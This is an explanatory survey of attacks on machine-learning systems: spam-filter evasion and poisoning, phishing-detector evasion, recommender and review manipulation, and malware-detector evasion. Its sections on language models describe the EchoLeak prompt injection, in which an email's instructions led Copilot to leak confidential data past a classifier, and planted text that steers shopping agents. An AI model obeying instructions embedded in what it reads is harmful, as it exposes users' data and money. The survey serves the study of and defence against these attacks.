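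*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled the contest between a spammer and a filter's owner as a game in which both have penalties and rewards. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change to a message and gains a reward if it gets through. He looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that bring the message's score below the filter's threshold, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the reward. The owner responds with a new filter. When a message looks legitimate, the new filter calculates which spam messages the spammer could have turned into it and how common those are. If they are common enough, it flags the message as spam.

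The researchers tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. The new filter, designed to anticipate the spammer's changes, missed 93 and flagged no legitimate mail. Swapping words for synonyms was less effective against the ordinary filter, which missed 408, but harder to anticipate, and the new filter missed 164.

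These results assume that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't realise the filter has changed. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the game never reached a stable state. Spammers overused words typical of legitimate email until the filter treated those words as signs of spam. They then stopped using them, and the filter went back to treating the words as signs of legitimate email.

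Lowd and Meek's 2005 paper *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* examined what a spammer could do with less knowledge. They trained a Bayesian filter and a maximum-entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both give each word a weight, but the maximum-entropy filter chooses its weights to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. They then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

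Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better, even when the attacker had no access to the filter. An attacker who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked needed fewer words still:

| Best attack of each kind | Test messages | Words needed, Bayesian filter | Words needed, maximum-entropy filter |
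|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the filter | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search for useful words | about 3,100 to 4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search | about 62,000 to 69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% fewer spam messages, but a spammer who could test messages against it needed fewer words to defeat it. It put very large weights on some words, which an attacker could find and use. Lowd and Meek point out that 100,000 test messages would be worth sending to get 10 million emails through, but not to reach 1,000 accounts. A large mail provider is therefore a more attractive target than a small company with its own filter.

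Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the attacks from the two searches cut the Bayesian filter's blocking of spam by 63% and 87%, and left the other filter blocking almost nothing. After retraining on a sample of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. The test was preliminary, covered one scenario, and assumed that the provider could obtain labelled examples faster than spammers could find new words.

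### Poisoning the filter

Spammers can supply some of the data used to retrain a filter. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two tests in which spam containing common words made a filter flag too much legitimate mail. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other.

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads that learns word scores in a similar way and sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. In their attack, someone sends messages full of ordinary words. The user or the filter correctly labels them as spam, and in the next round of training the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained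 nothing from keeping it on.

The attack messages were only 1% of the messages, but they were very long. At 2%, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined. A provider that checked message length would probably notice them.

A second attack targeted a single future message. For example, a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid could send the customer spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. Once retrained, the filter would treat the real bid as spam. In tests with 300 attack messages against a 5,000-message inbox, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target message changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. A well-informed attacker could keep the message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

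Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how much training on a message would harm the filter, before adding it to the training data. They trained small filters with and without the message and compared the filters' mistakes on 50 other messages. In a small trial, the defence caught every vocabulary-stuffed message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single bid, because that attack harms only a message that hasn't arrived yet.

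It isn't clear that spammers wanted to mount these attacks. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, replied that the idea resembled work from 2004 and that he hadn't seen spammers use such attacks. They may have had little commercial reason to, since a spammer who ruins a filter also lets in his competitors' spam, and hiding one bid is useful only to someone with a particular victim.

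### What happened at Gmail

Google has reported poisoning that worked in the opposite direction. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Elie Bursztein, who led the company's research on abuse, wrote that the most common form he and his colleagues saw was an attempt to shift the boundary between what a model treats as good and bad. Advanced spamming groups tried this on Gmail by reporting huge amounts of their own spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

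This attack takes less effort than writing giant messages and benefits the attacker more directly, since he is trying to get his own spam accepted. Gmail also can't simply remove the feature it uses, because users need a way to rescue legitimate mail. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, recommends preventing a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying most of the training data. An attacker then has to control many more accounts that look independent.

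Mail providers also came to rely less on the words in a message. Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail these checks. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts to use all three and keep the rate of spam reports below 0.3%.

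Authentication shows which domain sent a message, so a provider can keep a record of how that domain behaves. Getting a good reputation is harder than adding a few innocent words to a message, because a spammer has to send acceptable mail for some time or break into an account that already has a good record. But authentication doesn't show that a sender is honest. Criminals can register and authenticate their own domains, and a message sent from a supplier's hacked account also passes authentication.

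Spammers still disguise text from filters with misspellings, invisible characters and letters from other alphabets. Google built RETVec to counter this. It is a small model that turns each word into a list of numbers for the spam classifier. RETVec works from characters instead of a fixed vocabulary, and it is trained to give a misspelled word numbers close to those of the correct one. Writing "pr1ze" therefore helps a spammer less than it would against a filter that treats it as an unknown word. Google said in 2023 that RETVec had raised Gmail's spam detection rate by 38% and cut its false positives by 19.4%.

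### Detecting phishing pages

A phishing message usually directs its reader to a fake login page. Browsers and mail providers keep blocklists of known pages, but these can't contain a page that went up ten minutes ago. Trained detectors identify phishing from features of the page itself, such as how many of its links lead to other sites or whether it looks like a well-known brand's login page.

Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Raze to the Ground*, attacked six laboratory phishing detectors that classified pages mainly by their code. They designed 14 kinds of change that left a page looking and working as before, and wrote software that tried changes, checked the detector's score and kept whatever lowered it. Set to wrongly flag 1% of legitimate pages, the detectors caught between 72% and 97% of phishing pages before the attack and none after about 30 queries per page. Simpler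 changes from earlier research, made without seeing the score, had left the strongest detector catching at least 90%.

So the attack depends heavily on access to the score, which a deployed product doesn't have to reveal. Montaruli and colleagues didn't test any detectors in commercial use, which may also consider the age of the domain or the message that led to the page. Still, the results point to a weakness in any detector that relies on code a visitor never sees, since the attacker can rewrite that code with almost no effort.

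A phishing page that gets past the detector must still fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, tested this with 470 people in the United States. Each looked at screenshots of 15 pages and judged which were phishing. One group saw ordinary phishing pages among the real ones, and the other saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

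| Phishing page | Share of judgements that recognised it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51% |
| Evasive, with added typing errors | 85% |
| Evasive, with small images, a visible password or a new background | 50% to 56% |
| Evasive, made by real criminals | 63% |

Three of the four laboratory changes therefore fooled the detector without making people noticeably more suspicious. Few people remarked on the changes, and only 4% of comments on pages with a new background image mentioned the background. Typing errors were a poor choice for the attacker because people look for them. The criminals' own pages, which had evaded a commercial detector, were also easier to recognise than ordinary phishing pages, so real attackers seem to make their pages less convincing in order to evade the software.

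The participants knew they were looking for phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. People going through their email as usual would presumably do worse. Participants who often visited a brand's website were slightly more likely to misjudge pages connected with that brand, perhaps because they were overconfident. Relying on users to catch what the filter misses would be unwise.

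### Lost mail and missed mail

A false positive in a mail filter is much harder to notice than a refused payment, because the sender thinks the message arrived and the recipient doesn't know it exists. Nelson and colleagues note that the typical user rarely, if ever, opens the spam folder, so a lost job offer or legal notice may stay there until it no longer matters. The message also stays in the training data as spam unless someone corrects the label. Dalvi and colleagues accounted for the harm of false positives by weighting a lost message 10, 100 or 1,000 times as heavily as a missed spam. The right weight depends on how important the message is to its recipient, which the filter has no good way to estimate.

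The harm from a false negative varies even more. Most missed spam takes a second to delete, but one phishing message can give an intruder a password or a foothold on a company's network from which to reach other machines. Both count as one miss in a filter's detection rate. A company whose filter catches 99.9% of unwanted mail may still be badly exposed if the remaining 0.1% consists of messages written for its finance department.

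An intrusion can succeed even when the filter classifies an email correctly. In 2011, attackers sent employees of the security company RSA an email about a recruitment plan, with a malicious spreadsheet attached. The email went to the junk folder, but one employee retrieved it and opened the spreadsheet. The attackers then stole information about SecurID, the login tokens that RSA sold to other companies, and RSA had to offer its customers replacements. A filter that moves suspicious mail to a junk folder leaves the final decision to the person the attacker is trying to deceive, but deleting the mail would prevent users from recovering legitimate messages flagged by mistake.

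### Language models as writers and readers of mail

In the study by Yuan and colleagues, the most common complaint about the text of pages that people judged to be phishing was typing errors. Criminals can use language models to write text without these errors and to tailor each message to its reader. Tailoring used to take so long that it was worth doing only for valuable targets.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested automated spear phishing on 101 volunteers. Their software searched the web for information about each person and wrote an email based on what it found. These emails got 54% of recipients to click the link, the same share as emails written by human experts. Generic phishing emails got 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the automated emails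 could plausibly be between a third and three quarters, but their advantage over generic phishing is too large to put down to chance. The study counted clicks, and fewer people would have gone on to enter a password.

Well-written, varied messages weaken filters that depend on suspicious words or on similarity to earlier spam. They are less effective against filters that check the sender's reputation or the link, which still has to lead somewhere the attacker controls. Language models can also help defenders. In a test by the same researchers, one commercial model recognised over 97% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. The test set was small, though, and at the volume of a real mail service even a very low false-positive rate would mean many lost messages.

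AI assistants now summarise inboxes and answer questions about them. They read text from anyone who knows the address, which makes email an easy route for prompt injection. Tekeste and colleagues describe a general shift in attacks on language models, from small alterations of the input towards this kind of manipulation.

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this type, called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and documents. An attacker could send an email containing instructions for the assistant. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and put confidential information into a web address that the recipient's software opened automatically. The recipient didn't have to click anything or read the email. Microsoft had a classifier meant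 to catch injected instructions, but the researchers got past it by wording the email as if it were addressed to a person. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

The wording worked for much the same reason as "Thursday" and "agenda". Legitimate mail is full of instructions, such as "forward this to Anna" or "send me the latest figures", so a classifier strict enough to stop every one that might mislead an assistant would also stop a lot of ordinary business mail. Stopping the assistant from opening outside web addresses or sending messages without the user's approval is more promising, because it leaves attackers fewer ways to get data out of the mailbox.

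## Recommendation systems, from the early 2000s

Recommendation systems choose which products, songs or videos to show each person based almost entirely on what other people bought, played or watched. Anyone who can open accounts can supply some of that data, much as spammers influenced what filters learned by marking their own mail as "not spam" from accounts they controlled.

### How other people's ratings predict yours

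Collaborative filtering predicts what a person will like from the behaviour of people with similar tastes. In a standard version from the 1990s, the predicted rating of item $i$ by user $u$ is

$$\hat r_{u,i}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_{v} s_{uv}\,(r_{v,i}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_{v}\lvert s_{uv}\rvert}$$

The sums run over the other users $v$ who have rated the item. Here $r_{v,i}$ is $v$'s rating of it, $\bar r_v$ is the average of all $v$'s ratings, and $s_{uv}$ measures how closely $u$ and $v$ agree on the items they have both rated, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The formula subtracts each person's average because some people give everything four stars.

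Suppose Anna's average rating is 3 out of 5 and she hasn't seen a certain film. Ben, whose similarity to her is 0.9, gave it 2, which is 2 below his average. Carla, whose similarity is 0.6, gave it 3, which is 0.5 below hers. Anna's predicted rating is 3 + (0.9 × −2 + 0.6 × −0.5) / 1.5 = 1.6, so the site won't suggest the film.

The film's distributor now creates fake profiles. In each one, it rates well-known films much as most people do, which gives the profile a similarity of 0.75 to Anna. It also rates its own film 5, 2 above the profile's average.

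| Fake profiles | Anna's predicted rating |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 3.6 |

The distributor doesn't need to know that Anna exists, because the same profiles resemble anyone with ordinary tastes. But the attack has a large effect in this example because only two honest people have rated the film. If fifty people like Ben and fifty like Carla had rated it, three fake profiles would raise the prediction only from 1.6 to 1.7. New and obscure items are therefore the easiest to promote, and their sellers have the most to gain.

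### From ratings to feeds

Few users rate items, so most platforms now learn from what users do. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on recommenders, describes the data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. A 1 means that the user viewed or bought the item. A 0 is ambiguous, because the user may have disliked the item or never come across it. A model trained on this table gives each user-item pair a relevance score, and an attacker can add rows to the table by creating fake users.

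Scoring every video for every visitor would take too long on a large site. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, describes how YouTube splits the work between two neural networks. The first selects a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, based on the viewer's watch history. The second uses much more information about the viewer and each video to rank those candidates by expected watch time. Other platforms also predict likes, comments or shares and combine the predictions into one score.

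An attacker has to get a video through both stages. Fake accounts that watch it alongside popular videos may get it onto the candidate lists of people who like those videos. It is then ranked by predicted watch time, and if real viewers skip it, it should rank lower later. Fake activity therefore probably helps most with videos that people would watch if they came across them.

Within seconds, a view affects what the platform recommends to that viewer next, and it later becomes a training example for the next version of the model. As with blocked payments, the platform doesn't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. If fake accounts get a video recommended to many people and some real users watch it, their views contribute to further recommendations. Deleting the fake accounts afterwards removes only part of the effect.

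### How many fake profiles an attack needs

In 2002, O'Mahony, Hurley and Silvestre published some of the first studies of attacks that add false user profiles to collaborative filters. Researchers had mostly compared these filters by accuracy. The three argued that a filter's predictions should also stay stable under such attacks, and showed in experiments that false profiles could shift the predictions for a chosen item.

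In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (2004), Lam and Riedl tested two kinds of fake profile on a large set of film ratings. Profiles that gave each film roughly its average rating did more damage than profiles that rated films at random, because they resembled more of the real users. Algorithms that compared items with each other were harder to manipulate than those that compared users, as in Anna's case. The attacks barely changed the average error over all predictions, the usual measure of quality, so an operator who monitored only that measure would have missed them.

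Later researchers attacked more complicated recommenders. In 2018 Fang, Yang and colleagues studied one that follows the links between users and items through a network. By adding fake users equal to 1% of the real ones, they got a target item recommended to as many as 580 times more people in some tests. The multiple is so large partly because an item that almost nobody sees can gain a great deal and still be rare. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) showed on live services, including YouTube, Amazon and eBay, that they could change the related items on display by making it appear that the same visitors were looking at two items together.

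Most of the experiments give the attacker help that a real one would lack. *Spattack* (2025) objects that some published attacks assume access to all or a large part of users' histories, although platforms keep this data private. Attackers must also avoid detection. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), fake profiles designed for the greatest effect on one model tend to be conspicuous, while too much disguise can stop an attack from working on other models. The paper's method adds plausible written reviews to the fake ratings, because many newer recommenders also use review text.

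These attacks can be harder than they sound when their size is given as a percentage of users. On a service with 100 million users, 1% is a million fake accounts. But promoting an obscure item to a small audience takes far fewer, and criminals have run thousands of them.

### Ten thousand fake listeners

Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, ran the best-documented scheme of this kind between 2017 and 2024, though he wanted royalties rather than recommendations. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), alleges that he had as many as 10,000 active accounts on services such as Spotify and Apple Music, all playing songs he owned. In an October 2017 email, he calculated that his 1,040 accounts could each play about 636 songs a day, or 661,440 plays in all. At half a cent per play, that came to $3,307 a day, or about $1.2 million a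 year.

Smith knew that the services looked for sudden surges in plays of a single song. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. He therefore spread the plays over a huge catalogue of AI-generated songs, which the head of an AI music company supplied by the thousands each week. WFAE's *NC man receives 18-month sentence in first-ever music stream fraud case* (2026) reports that in April 2023 his songs received 81 million plays from family plans on YouTube Music, while Taylor Swift's whole catalogue received 9.3 million.

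The services' checks flagged him repeatedly. A distributor questioned one of his songs in March 2018 and said in October that it would remove his releases. A streaming service accused him of fraud in March 2019. He denied wrongdoing each time. The scheme ran for about five more years, so flagging him achieved little while he could move to another distributor or open new accounts.

He pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and on 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit almost $8.1 million. It was the first US federal criminal case of its kind, but in March 2024 a Danish court had given an 18-month sentence to a man who used bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks, according to Music Business Worldwide.

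Streaming services generally pay musicians from a shared pool, divided by plays, so Smith's income came out of other musicians' earnings. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did this man outstream Taylor Swift on YouTube Music?* reports that his lawyers called the loss per artist negligible. An industry alliance told the court that every fake play had diluted every real one. Both can be true. If one play in a thousand is fake, each musician loses only 0.1%, so nobody notices or complains. Smith's case shows that faked behaviour can pass for real listening for years, but not that it led real people to hear his songs.

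### Romania's annulled election

A recommender was more central to the dispute over Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom few had expected to do well, won the first round on 24 November. Romanian intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign with over 25,000 accounts (Quaritsch, 2026, *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*). In December the Constitutional Court annulled the result, citing online manipulation and breaches of campaign finance rules.

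TikTok has confirmed part of this. According to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026), the company reported a network of 27,217 accounts, run through a seller of fake engagement, that posted mass comments to promote Georgescu and the political party AUR. The report dates the network to December 2024, so it is unclear how much of its activity came before the November vote. TikTok also said it had removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians during 2024.

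The coordination is well supported, since both a government and TikTok itself described it. The fake accounts changed the outcome only if they led TikTok to show Georgescu's videos to more people and enough of those people voted for him as a result. Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated either step. TikTok could investigate the first step by recalculating its recommendations without the fake accounts. Linking the extra views to votes would be much harder, because the ballot is secret and Georgescu also had real supporters who shared his videos.

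The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 to examine whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommender, and how it handled political advertising. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when a Commission spokesman said that the Commission was also considering evidence from later elections, according to Gândul's *TikTok riscă o amendă uriașă după alegerile prezidențiale din România*. A fine could reach 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover. A finding against TikTok wouldn't establish whether votes shifted, because the law concerns how the company managed the risk.

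### Fake reviews

The evidence of an effect is stronger for fake reviews. In *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio watched private Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers bought reviews, then tracked the products. Ratings rose for a short time. By comparing sales around a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, they concluded that the fake reviews caused a large increase in sales. After sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the extra customers had mostly bought poor products. Sellers profit both from shoppers impressed by the ratings and from shoppers who see a product only because Amazon ranks it higher, and the study can't fully separate the two groups.

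Language models have made fake reviews cheaper to write. The marketplace AliExpress said in its 2026 risk assessment that generative AI had made it increasingly hard to tell fake reviews from real ones (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Text written for AI shoppers

A language model can now read product pages and reviews, recommend a purchase and sometimes complete it. Sellers write much of the text that the model reads, so they may be able to manipulate its recommendations without fake accounts. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers an assistant that only summarises reviews. Someone could still hide an instruction in a review to make the summary favour one product or discredit its rivals.

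Plain persuasion can work too. *AgentLAB* (2026), a set of tests for attacks that unfold over many steps, told a shopping agent to buy cheaply. Without interference, the agent chose nearly the cheapest suitable item. The researchers then planted claims in search results and on product pages, such as that premium goods last three times longer. In one run, the agent paid $49.99 when prices started at $13.71. Overall, the planted text led the agent to choose options two to three times more expensive, although its instructions hadn't changed.

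*Advertising to Agents* (2026) gathers several studies that found similar effects with many kinds of text. Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) raised a product's chance of being recommended by adding a specially designed string of text to its description. Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) did the same with wording that exploits cognitive biases, though some of their edits lowered the product's chances. Allouah and colleagues (2025) found that shopping agents favour certain positions on the page, which vary by model, and penalise items labelled as sponsored. When Faghih and colleagues (2025) edited a software tool's description to sound more assertive and to present the tool as better maintained, two language models used the tool over ten times more often.

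These percentages and multiples don't measure what the buyer loses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) offers a better measure, setting a price difference against a persuasive cue and adjusting it until the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If a "bestseller" badge offsets a $4 difference, a seller could add the badge, charge almost $4 more and still win the sale. Kireev and colleagues similarly proposed measuring attacks on fraud models in money.

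The definition of a successful attack also matters. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) counts an answer as endorsing a planted product even when the agent adds a caveat such as "test it yourself". That seems right, since the user still sees the seller's product at the top of the list.

A hidden command in a review is plainly an attack, but defenders have trouble deciding whether to block ordinary sales copy. *Advertising to Agents* examines such copy and tries to separate the influence of praise from that of facts a buyer could check. If praise alone sways an agent, a filter for injected commands will not flag the page. Accuracy checks may not catch the manipulation either. *A Cue's Hidden Price* cites work in which changing only an item's title increased its exposure but left the recommender's overall performance largely unchanged. Lam and Riedl found much the same with fake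 ratings twenty years earlier.

Competition could make this worse. Nestaas and colleagues (2025) describe the manipulation of AI search as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller gains by manipulating the search regardless of what the others do, but sellers as a group end up worse off. Most of the experiments take place in simulated shops, so they show that text can steer the models' choices but not how much money real sellers make from it.

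### Is recommendation a safety matter?

A recommender can also do harm when nobody attacks it. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in 2017. The inquest heard that in her last six months she had saved, liked or shared about 16,300 items on Instagram, and that about 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide. In 2022 the coroner found that online content had contributed more than minimally to her death. He noted that the platforms' algorithms had selected some of the material she had not asked for.

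Researchers have tried to measure how readily a feed does this. For *Deadly by Design* (2022), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened eight TikTok accounts in the names of 13-year-olds and used them to pause on and like videos about body image and mental health. One account received content about suicide within 2.6 minutes. Such tests show what a feed can serve but not how many teenagers receive it, because few real users like every video on one subject and eight accounts are a small sample.

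On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that TikTok's feed breaks EU law by drawing people into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including videos about sadness, isolation and body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Part of its reasoning, according to a Czech news report, is that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to how long someone watches (ČT24, *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*). The Commission wants TikTok to stop using watch time and rely more on stated preferences. TikTok rejects the findings as inaccurate, according to Báo Gia Lai's *EU yêu cầu TikTok điều chỉnh thuật toán*, and can respond before any final decision.

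Watch time is a poor measure of how videos affect teenagers, because they may keep watching whether they are distressed or delighted. The case against the platforms is also complicated, because people who already feel low may seek out distressing videos. A link between heavy viewing and self-harm therefore doesn't prove that the viewing came first.

Sceptics point to experiments in which changing the feed had little effect on people's political views. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. People spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes, knowledge and polarisation didn't measurably change. Liu and colleagues (2025) had almost 9,000 people use a replica of YouTube with either balanced or slanted recommendations, and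 found only limited effects on their political opinions.

Reordering a feed does sometimes change how people feel about political opponents. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people to show them more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to political opponents. Their feelings towards the other party moved by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is a small change, though the experiment lasted only ten days.

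We can learn little about self-harm from these experiments, because they measured the average political views of adults, and an average can hide severe harm to a few people. If a feed seriously harmed one user in 10,000, it would harm 10,000 people on a platform with 100 million users. An experiment with 20,000 participants would include about two such people, too few to detect, and no ethics board would let researchers push self-harm videos at vulnerable teenagers to get a clearer answer. The causal effect remains unproven, but the political experiments are weak grounds for calling it small. Given how bad the harm could be, it seems reasonable to treat recommendation to children as a safety matter without waiting for proof.

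### Risk assessments and audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public health and children. The assessment must cover how their recommenders contribute to these risks and how adversaries could worsen them through fake accounts or automated abuse. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce the risks they find, and Article 37 requires them to pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year.

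The auditor gives each duty a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and recommends changes unless the verdict is positive. The results look encouraging at first. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the totals:

| Verdict | 2024 audits | 2025 audits |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

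KPMG, which compiled these figures, is one of the auditors. The figures cover every duty in the Act, including many that are easy to check, such as keeping documents. Almost every platform still failed at least one duty. Of the 21 platforms whose 2025 audits Compact counted, 19 received a negative opinion.

Auditors were least thorough on the duties that matter most for recommenders, which are in Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 audits from the first round. Most auditors checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. They seldom judged whether the countermeasures worked, partly because the law sets no benchmark. Nobody can tell from such checks whether 10,000 fake accounts would change what a feed shows. To find out, an auditor would have to run the accounts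 with the platform's permission and measure what other users then saw.

Only X received negative verdicts on these two articles. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommender affected the risks. X's policy was to leave borderline posts up but show them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for treating this policy only as a protection, when it might also add to the risk. X declined to carry out the recommendations and hired another auditor, BDO, for the following year.

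BDO then withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was already investigating X. An association of audit firms recommends this, reasoning that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. In the first round, auditors had likewise withheld opinions on risk management at AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Albert suspects the real reason is fear of liability, and argues that auditors are withholding opinions where a further check would be most useful.

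The practice was still common in 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's measures to protect minors, and that Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the retailer Shein, including how Shein explains its recommender and lets customers change it. Auditors could be blunt when they did give an opinion. AliExpress had rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as "very low", but FTI, by then its auditor, wrote that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit products were effective enough.

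## Malware detection, from the early 2010s

Malware is software written to do harm, such as stealing passwords or encrypting a company's files until it pays a ransom. Antivirus products originally recognised it by signatures, which are patterns, often distinctive runs of bytes, that analysts have found in known malicious files. Signatures rarely flag harmless software, but an analyst needs a copy of the malware to create one, and a small change to the malware can be enough to break the match. He, Mao and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems* that vendors turned to machine-learning models because signatures generalised poorly. A model can classify a new file by its resemblance to earlier ones. Cylance, a company founded in 2012, marketed its model as a replacement for signatures, while most of its competitors used both.

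A malware author has more freedom than someone who runs fake listeners, because he writes the whole file that the detector examines. But the file still has to run on the victim's computer.

### What a detector examines

Most detectors use static analysis, which examines a file without running it. The features can include the file's size and layout, the text inside it, the permissions an Android app requests and the operating-system functions a program calls. Some models take in the file's raw bytes instead. Static analysis is quick and safe, but malware authors can hide the working part of a program by keeping it compressed or encrypted until it runs.

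Dynamic analysis runs the file in a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can do no damage, and records its behaviour, such as which files it changes. This reveals more but takes longer, and some malware stays idle when it detects a sandbox.

A product usually combines these methods. According to Securelist, Kaspersky uses static and dynamic models alongside detection rules and statistics from its servers, and human analysts examine the cases that remain unclear. Some vendors run their model on the customer's computer, where an attacker who buys the product can reverse-engineer the model. Others keep the model on their own servers. Legal limits and bandwidth make it hard to send every file there, so the customer's software often sends only the features. An attacker can then learn which features the model uses without seeing the model.

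### Attacking a PDF detector

The early attacks on spam filters worked against linear models, which add up a weight for each word. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, describes a growing belief around 2013 that non-linear models, which combine features in more complicated ways, might be harder to evade. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), first presented in 2013, showed that non-linear models could be evaded too.

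The researchers attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Let $x_0$ be the features of the attacker's original file, and let $g(x)$ be the model's score for a file with features $x$, where a higher score is more suspicious. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{x}\ g(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,x_0)\le d_{\max}\ \text{ and }\ x\ge x_0$$

The first condition limits how far the file may move from the original. The second allows the attacker to add content but not remove it, because part of a PDF can't feasibly be removed without damaging the file. The attack uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes the small change that lowers the score fastest. It continues past the threshold, because the detector's owner could move the threshold slightly and catch a file that had only just passed.

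A model's scores are unreliable for files unlike any in its training data, and an attack that only tries to lower the score can produce such a file. To counter this, Biggio and colleagues added a term that favoured files resembling known harmless ones.

They considered one attacker who knew everything about the model and another who knew only its type and features and so had to train a substitute on his own files. They concluded that attackers could easily evade such detectors. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, this was the first evidence that non-linear malware detectors were vulnerable.

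### From features back to a working program

Gradient descent gives the attacker a list of feature values, but the attacker needs a file. An image is easy to rebuild from its pixel values, but a program's features don't determine its code, and some combinations of features may not correspond to any working program.

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, set out four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must be able to alter the program automatically, and the altered program must still do what the original did. It must also look plausible to a person who inspects it. The change must survive any cleaning done before the file reaches the model, such as the removal of unused code. An earlier attack on Android detectors failed this last requirement because it added permissions that the app never used,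 which a simple check could discard.

If an attacker copies a piece of code from a harmless app to gain one reassuring feature, other features come with it, and some may look suspicious. Pierazzi and colleagues wrote software that accounted for these side effects. It collected pieces of code from harmless Android apps, calculated the full effect of each on the detector's score, and inserted a suitable selection into a malicious app in places where it would never run.

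The researchers used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018 to test the attack on an ordinary detector and on one hardened to rely less heavily on a few features. Every altered app the software built evaded the detector it targeted, and building one usually took a few minutes. But the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, and the success rate excludes apps on which the tools crashed. An automatic test confirmed that the altered apps installed and started, but it couldn't check everything they did.

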